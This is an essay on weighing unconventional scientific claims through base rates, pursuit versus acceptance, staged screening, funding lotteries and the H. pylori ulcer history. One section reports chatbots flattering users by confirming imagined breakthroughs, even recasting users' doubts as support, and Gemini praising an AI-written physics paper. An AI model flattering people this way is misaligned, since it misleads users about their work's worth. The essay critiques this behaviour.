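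The last two are the strongest signs because a reader can use them to refute a claim. Aaronson describes a paper claiming that a logic problem called 3SAT takes exponentially long to solve. If its argument also works for 2SAT, a simpler version that computers solve quickly, it must contain a mistake. Physicists tested OPERA's result similarly by applying its neutrino speed to the supernova.

People can disagree about the vaguer signs, as they can about Kuhn's values. In the comments, a reader objected that a celebrated method for recognizing prime numbers also lacked a new idea, neglected earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed, saying he had immediately seen a big new idea in it. The Jacobian counterexample would probably have failed several of the tests, since it was a bare formula in a short post. Aaronson warned that neither failing a test nor passing all ten settles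 whether a paper is right.

Good presentation is weaker evidence that a paper is correct once it becomes easy to imitate. Aaronson estimated that at least 60% of claimed breakthroughs that were wrong did not use TeX. If 98% of correct ones did, correct papers were at least 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5, times as likely as wrong ones to use it. Anyone can now have a language model typeset a paper in TeX. If 95% of wrong papers use TeX and the figure for correct ones is still 98%, that ratio falls to 1.03.

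### Polished prose after language models

Technical prose used to take time and training, so it was some evidence that the author knew the subject. Language models have made it easy to produce. In 2025, a writer called eggsyntax warned on the discussion site LessWrong that a growing number of people believed they had made a discovery with a chatbot's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* describes the typical case. After a long conversation, the chatbot's replies confirm a breakthrough in physics, mathematics or the study of consciousness. The person has never published peer-reviewed research in the field, and the text is full of words such as "recursive," "fractal" and "quantum." The replies may even present the person's doubts as evidence that the idea is valid.

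The post advises such people to give the idea to a different model, with its memory turned off, without saying whose idea it is, and to decide in advance how much weight to give the answer. If the idea survives, the post advises them to state a measurable prediction publicly before testing it.

A new model's criticism is probably more informative than its approval. In Ho and colleagues' test of research proposals, models approved sound proposals only 1.2 times as often as weak ones. Approval would therefore raise a 0.5% chance that an idea is sound to about 0.6%, and asking the same model again would add little. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes how Gemini 3.0 called an AI-generated physics paper a breakthrough until the author mentioned earlier work. GPT-5.1 pointed out that the paper added nothing new, but none of the models pointed out that the paper's criteria did not apply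 to the theories it discussed. Newer models may do better.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how the value of complex prose has changed. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those written with a language model's help. They scored complexity by sentence and word length, then checked which preprints from 2023 onward had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

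More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but with a lower chance among papers written with one. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. The study can't show that language models caused the change, because researchers who used them may have differed in other ways. It also measured approval, not how often the papers were correct.

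Editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal, found a similar problem in their own records. *More Versus Better* (2026) describes how they used a detection program to estimate the share of AI writing in submissions since 2021. Submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Newport reports in *Easy is Overrated* that a standard measure of readability fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026.

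Carrigan quotes figures on how editors treated these manuscripts in *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published*. When more than 30% of the writing came from AI, editors were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to reject a manuscript without review. They invited revisions of 3.2% of manuscripts with at least 70% AI writing, and of more than three times that share of manuscripts with little AI writing. The editors probably did not recognize the text as AI-written, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

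Other evidence is more favorable to AI-assisted writing. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that such writing isn't simply a marker of lower quality. But journals had already published these articles, so the sample would have left out many of the weakest manuscripts. AI-assisted writing could still be a bad sign among submissions even if it is nearly neutral among published papers.

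The eggsyntax post also says that a language model's involvement is not by itself a reason to dismiss an idea. The Jacobian counterexample of 2026 confirmed this, since it came from a mathematician working with one. Large numbers of AI-written papers can still take a lot of work to sort through, even when many are correct. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution," because mathematicians have limited attention and a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it. This is a better argument against releasing manuscripts too fast for people to read than against the proofs themselves.

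In fields without proof checkers, language models may also lower the base rate of correct claims by making claims easier to write up. If they double the number of wrong claims but add no correct ones, 5 claims in 2,000 will be correct. A claim with three independent signs in its favor, with likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 4, then has a 33% chance of being right instead of 50%.

### The ideas nobody remembers

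The main objection to learning from famous cases is that historians chose most of them because the idea won. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how often a trait appears among correct ideas and among wrong ones, including the wrong ideas that people rejected and forgot. For example, people with wrong theories can persist for decades, so persistence looks like a better sign than it is if we study only Polanyi, who kept working on his theory after eminent scientists rejected it, and Shechtman, who kept defending his measurement.

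Some correct ideas are missing from the famous cases too, because their authors gave up after a rejection and nobody else had the same idea. The famous cases therefore overrepresent ideas with stubborn authors, or with evidence that other people could find independently.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe the evidence. The glacial debris Wegener cited now looks important and his Greenland surveys look foolish, but he presented both in the same book. A historian judging today how strong each piece of evidence was can hardly avoid using what geologists learned later.

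A better sample would include every unconventional claim submitted to a particular journal or funder in a particular period, even the rejected ones. People who did not know the outcomes would record which signs each claim showed, using definitions fixed in advance. Researchers would then need to find out which claims were correct. They would have to pay to test at least a random selection of the claims nobody had pursued, because otherwise they would count untested ideas as wrong.

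The 2024 ICLR submissions meet the first requirement because the records include rejected papers. But the outcome in that dataset is the reviewers' opinion, which is the judgment being tested. Mathematics is closer to what is needed because a proof checker can confirm correct claims without reviewers. If a claim has no formal proof, a person would still have to find the mistake or complete the argument.

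The sample would also have to be large. Suppose a sign appears with 60% of correct claims and 12% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. With 5 correct claims and 500 wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 2 to 11. With 100 correct claims, it would narrow to about 4 to 7. If only 0.5% of claims are correct, a sample would need about 20,000 claims to include 100 correct ones.

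## Choosing what to test without deciding what is true

If only 5 in 1,000 unconventional claims are correct, even a claim with three good signs is about as likely to be wrong as right. Such a claim is too uncertain for a textbook, but it could easily justify an experiment.

### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it. Scientists pursue a theory by working on it, for instance by stating it more exactly, drawing out its consequences and testing them. When they choose what to pursue, they often have no direct evidence yet, so they use weaker arguments, such as an analogy with another field. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that scientists can sensibly pursue two rival theories at once, although they could not accept both.

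The nineteenth-century chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius separated the decision to test a theory from the decision to accept it. He did extensive work on atomic weights while publicly listing the problems with John Dalton's atomic theory. According to *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017), Berzelius worked on the theory to find out whether chemists should accept it.

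Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is currently best often disagree instead about which will be best later, or which addresses the most important questions. In 1550, for example, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, but an astronomer who knew this could still have worked on it because he expected it to become the better theory or thought it addressed more important questions.

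Polanyi's defense of the filter gives scientists a reason not to accept implausible claims, but they still have to decide which ones to test.

### When a test is worth its cost

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing what to test as a problem of economics, because ideas are plentiful and testing them takes time, energy and money. He thought a scientist who examined every foolish theory would need a miracle to reach the true one. The physicist Steven Weinberg had the same problem in 1992, when he was receiving about fifty new physics papers every week. Peirce's answer, the *economy of research*, was to choose the work likely to teach us the most for the resources it uses.

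In its simplest form, the rule is to test an idea if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the idea is correct, V is the value of finding that out, and C is the cost of the test. Suppose the test costs 10 units and a correct idea would be worth 5,000. The test is then worth running if the idea has more than a 0.2% chance of being right. One reviewer might put that chance at 0.5% and another at 50%. They disagree completely about the idea, but both should vote to test it.

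This version gives no credit for learning that an idea is wrong. If that knowledge is worth R, the rule becomes

p × V + (1 − p) × R > C

An idea with a 0.5% chance of being right and a value of 1,000 adds 5 units to the left side, which is not enough to justify a test that costs 10. If a negative result is worth 8 units, perhaps because it rules out a family of similar ideas, the total is about 13 and the test is worth running. Peirce compared this to the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the field whatever the answer. Physicists made a similar case for the Large Hadron Collider, which they expected to be informative whether or not it found the Higgs boson.

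Tests can also mislead. Nyrup's model includes the chance that a test supports a false idea or counts against a true one. Either result can leave scientists worse off than if they had not run the test.

A funder with a limited budget also has to compare sets of projects. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer describe a case in which the most promising theory would use the whole budget, but the same money could fund two others. The pair may be the better choice even if one of them is less promising on its own. They also distinguish what is worth pursuing for one scientist from what is worth pursuing for a community. A field may need some, but not all, of its scientists to work on an unlikely idea.

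### Whether likely truth matters

The rule still contains p, so a funder still has to judge how likely an idea is to be true. Philosophers disagree about how much this judgment should count. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientist who wants true beliefs should pursue the best-supported theory, because working on a false one will probably produce more falsehoods. In his view, working on a weaker theory makes sense only as part of a division of labor in which others work on the stronger one.

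Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory shows that the theory is false, which is itself a truth. There may also be little left to learn from a well-supported theory. He gives the example of the "fifth force," a proposed addition to the known forces of nature that physicists had refuted by the end of 1990. Some of them kept running the experiments even though the idea had almost no chance of being right. The experiments were cheap because the equipment was already in place, and they could improve the physicists' techniques and might detect some other departure from Newton's law of gravitation.

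Fischer (2026), in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, therefore proposes judging the experiment as well as the theory. An experiment is more promising if it gives a clear, precise signal and can respond to many different conditions. In the 1960s, for example, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were using an antenna sensitive to a wide range of radiation when they discovered the microwave background that fills the universe, which they had not been looking for. An experiment also requires fewer resources if its design is simple and it builds on existing equipment and skills. A reviewer can assess most of these features without deciding whether the theory is true, but counting existing equipment as an advantage favors established lines of research.

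Paul Feyerabend, who also criticized Lakatos, raised a more radical objection. We judge an idea's promise by what we currently know, but a successful idea may change that knowledge. Feyerabend concluded that we can tell only afterward which ideas deserved to be pursued. *What Should We Do in Science?*, a blog post from the University of Turku, replies that funders don't need to predict the result. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but engineers can estimate whether an expensive experiment is likely to answer the question.

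That reply works when someone can already describe a good experiment. Feyerabend's objection remains a problem for reviewers who set p at zero, because then no value, however large, can justify a test. A reviewer who gives a very odd idea a 0.1% chance will support some cheap tests. Neither probability is high enough to accept the idea, but the difference can determine whether anyone pursues it.

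### Screening a thousand claims

A funder can save a lot of money by testing in stages. In the example of 1,000 claims, 5 of which are correct, suppose a full test costs 10 units and is always right. Testing every claim costs 10,000 units and finds all 5.

Now suppose a quick first screen costs 1 unit per claim and passes 90% of the correct claims and 10% of the wrong ones. Screening every claim costs 1,000 units. On average, 4.5 correct claims and 99.5 wrong ones pass, and testing these 104 costs another 1,040 units. The funder spends 2,040 units in total and can expect to find 4.5 of the 5 correct claims. The table compares this with other plans.

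| Plan | Total cost | Correct claims found | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every claim | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Screen that passes 90% of correct and 10% of wrong claims, then test | 2,040 | 4.5 | about 450 |
| Screen that passes 92% of correct and 74% of wrong claims, then test | about 8,410 | 4.6 | about 1,830 |
| Screen that passes 10% of both, then test | 2,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| Test 100 claims chosen at random | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |

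About 96% of the claims that pass the screen in the second row are wrong. The screen is still useful because each of these mistakes wastes only one full test.

The third row uses the average rates at which language models approved sound and weak research proposals in Ho and colleagues' test. Such a lenient screen saves little money, although a language model would probably cost much less than 1 unit per claim. The fourth row is for a screen based only on how unconventional a claim is, which passes correct and wrong claims equally often. Testing claims chosen at random would find just as many correct ones for half the money.

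After using the screen in the second row, the funder could also test the 896 claims it rejected. Those tests would cost 8,960 units and find 0.5 correct claims on average, so they would be worthwhile only if a correct claim were worth more than about 17,900 units. A cure for a common disease might be worth that much.

### The bacteria in the stomach

Most peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine) turned out to come from a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Microscopists had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but for much of the twentieth century doctors blamed acid, stress or a combination of causes.

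In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria. He had used a common stain that shows tissue structure very well but shows these spiral bacteria poorly. A silver stain shows them much better. A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had already warned about this problem in a paper that Palmer cited.

The usual account is that Palmer's study ended research on the bacterial theory for about thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. Palmer can hardly have killed a line of research that few people were still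 following. (The search covered mostly American papers, so it could have missed work elsewhere.)

Doctors had reasons to lose interest before 1954. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion helped many patients.

These were good reasons not to accept the bacterial theory, but weaker reasons to stop testing it. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that the theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because researchers still had clear questions to work on and could have challenged Palmer's method. The case for pursuing it also looks strong by Peirce's standard, since ulcers were common and silver-staining a few dozen more samples would have cost very little.

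The Greek doctor John Lykoudis pursued the idea without a microscope. From 1958 he treated ulcer patients with a mixture of antibiotics, about 30,000 of them by his own count. In 1967 he asked the government to test the mixture on 50 patients and compare them with 50 who received the usual treatment. He wrote that the experts' refusal to approve it was understandable, "but their refusal to test it is not." The government turned him down, and a medical disciplinary committee later fined him.

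Kimball Atwood, who tells this story on Science-Based Medicine, thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly but points out how much he resembled a quack. Lykoudis relied on testimonials, kept no record of how each patient fared and never identified the bacteria. For that reason, a trial would have been very useful. It would have cost little and could have shown whether he was a quack or had made a real discovery.

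### Was acceptance slow?

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, tried to grow them. Laboratory staff threw out the first 34 cultures when nothing had grown after two days. The 35th sat undisturbed over a five-day Easter break in 1982, and colonies appeared.

Many specialists were unconvinced. Walter Peterson, one of the skeptics, recalled on Good Morning America that Marshall had seemed like a zealot and had called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia." The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* describes how Marshall drank a broth of the bacteria in July 1984. His stomach became inflamed, but he did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment supported only part of the theory. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients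 infected with the bacterium. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Atwood argues that the discovery could hardly have come much sooner, and disagrees with the common account of it as a story of dogmatic doctors. Doctors could not easily take samples from living patients' stomachs until flexible endoscopes became common in the late 1970s, and microbiologists had only recently learned to culture such hard-to-grow bacteria. Doctors also had strong evidence that acid mattered, because drugs that reduced it healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, though the ulcers usually returned when treatment stopped.

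This explains much of the delay in identifying the bacterium, but less about why nobody ran a trial like the one Lykoudis proposed, which needed neither an endoscope nor a culture. Atwood would object that doctors should know which bacterium they are treating before they prescribe several antibiotics, and for routine care he is surely right. But a trial with 50 treated patients would have put far fewer people at risk than Lykoudis was already treating.

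After 1982, scientists began investigating the theory before they accepted it. *Delayed Gratification*, an article in a student research journal, describes a workshop in Brussels where Marshall presented his findings. Microbiologists began projects to look for the bacteria, while many gastroenterologists scoffed. The official recommendation came twelve years after the first culture, which is not obviously too long for a change in treatment that affected millions of people. Investigating the theory in the meantime required only a few laboratories.

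### When everyone hears the same bad news

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to illustrate that scientists may do worse by sharing results too quickly. In his model, each scientist tries whichever of two methods currently seems better, then revises their opinion of the methods using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse, a well-connected community may abandon it all at once, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

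In a simplified example, an old treatment is known to work for 50% of patients, and a new one really works for 60%. Five doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a doctor drops it if it works for fewer than half of the patients they know about.

- If the doctors keep their results to themselves, each has about a 17% chance of dropping the treatment. The chance that all five drop it is about 1 in 8,000.
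- If they pool their results, they decide from 50 patients. Each is less likely to be misled, but there is about a 6% chance that all five drop the treatment together.

Sharing results makes each doctor's judgment more accurate, but it also makes the doctors more likely to be wrong at the same time. With more data, the whole group is less likely to drop the better treatment, and the chance falls below 0.2% if each doctor treats 40 patients before deciding. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor made a related criticism of Zollman's model in 2017. They reported that the advantage of limited communication disappears under many other settings.

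Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can keep an idea alive, but if they also share little with each other, the community may never settle on the truth. He therefore recommends *transient diversity*, variety that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that ways of preserving variety can delay agreement on a theory that works.

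The ulcer case now looks like a poor illustration of the model. Radomski and colleagues found that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's results could spread. They add that when a flawed study reaches more people, more people can notice the flaw. Šešelja and Straßer even think information traveled too slowly in this case, since the advantages of silver staining were already in print. The model still describes something that could happen, but it gives funders no good reason to discourage scientists from sharing results. A safer remedy would be to pay one or two groups to continue their work for a fixed time after a disappointing result, while everyone shares their data.

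### Lotteries

Panels that average reviewers' scores tend to fund ideas that few reviewers dislike. A lottery gives every eligible proposal the same chance. If 100 proposals qualify for 10 grants, a correct idea that the panel would have ranked sixtieth has a 10% chance of funding instead of none. But the idea the panel would have ranked first drops from certain funding to a 10% chance, so a lottery funds fewer good ideas than the panel would when the panel's ranking is good.

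Most serious proposals therefore combine a lottery with a minimum standard. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, simulated a population of laboratories that differed in how often they reported false results. Laboratories that published more were more likely to pass their methods on to new laboratories, which rewarded fast, careless work. Lotteries restricted to laboratories with rigorous methods reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published negative results and reviewers caught more errors.

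The simulation assumed that funders could tell how rigorous a laboratory was, which is difficult in practice. It also measured false positives, so it doesn't show that lotteries help correct ideas that would otherwise be rejected. Smaldino and colleagues cite other researchers who expect lotteries to support more high-risk work, save applicants' time and reduce bias. Whether a lottery helps unconventional ideas depends heavily on the minimum standard for entry. If reviewers treat conflict with accepted views as a lack of rigor, they will exclude those ideas before the draw.

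New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since 2013. Such programs show that a funder can run a lottery, but not whether the lottery picks better ideas. To find out, reviewers could score every eligible proposal without affecting the draw, and years later the funder could check whether high-scoring winners had done better than low-scoring ones. An ordinary panel can't learn this, because it never funds the proposals it scores lowest.

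### One reviewer's right to fund

Another rule lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given reviewers this right in one of its programs. Under this rule, a proposal that divides reviewers can still be funded, whereas a panel that follows its harshest member would reject it.

Suppose each of three reviewers independently supports 30% of correct unconventional ideas and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the results of applying two rules to the 1,000 claims.

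| Rule | Correct claims funded | Wrong claims funded |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three reviewers support it | 1.1 | 7 |
| Any one reviewer supports it | 3.3 | 142 |

The second rule funds three times as many correct claims as the first, but about twenty times as many wrong ones. At 10 units per test, it costs about 1,370 units more and finds 2.2 more correct claims, which is roughly 620 units per additional correct claim. The rule would be a good way to choose inexpensive experiments with large potential rewards, but a very bad way to approve drugs.

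The gain depends on reviewers having different opinions. If all three learned the same standard and dislike the same ideas, letting any one of them approve a proposal adds little. A funder can limit the number of wrong claims by giving each reviewer only one such approval a year, so they save it for the idea they believe in most. These figures are invented. To learn its own figures, a program would have to record which proposals got through on one vote.

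### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a different way to use a minority's knowledge. They ask people what they think the answer is and how they expect others to answer, then pick the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it even if most people said yes.

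The same method could apply to a disputed scientific claim. Suppose 35% of specialists would believe the claim if it were true, and 10% would if it were false. They all know these figures and at first think the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each then sees some evidence and forms an opinion. If the claim is true, the votes and predictions in a group of 100 would be roughly as follows.

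| | Number of specialists | Share they expect to believe the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the claim | 35 | 29% |
| Do not believe it | 65 | 20% |
| Whole group | 100 | 24% on average |

A majority vote would reject the claim, since 35% believe it. But the group predicted that only 24% would, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the claim is true.

Nobody knows for certain whether the claim is true, so each person's prediction of the share who accept it falls between 10% and 35%, and so does the average. The actual share is above that average if the claim is true (35%) and below it if the claim is false (10%). The rule therefore gets the right answer in both cases, even though most specialists reject the claim in both.

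The rule requires people to answer honestly and to have a realistic idea of how others would respond if the claim were true and if it were false. It also requires the claim to attract more support when it is true than when it is false. If nobody has evidence that bears on the question, support is the same in both cases and the rule cannot distinguish them. The audience at Polanyi's hearing in 1921 could not have used it to learn about a force that physicists had not yet discovered.

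Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and on the prices of artworks. They reported that it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. These questions had known answers, and in many cases some of the people asked probably knew them, so the conditions were more favorable than they would be for an untested scientific idea.

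The method also needs many more people than a typical review panel has. With 100 specialists, the share who believe the claim would typically vary by about 5 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 11 points is fairly informative. With 10 specialists, it would vary by about 15 points, so an 11-point gap would mean very little.
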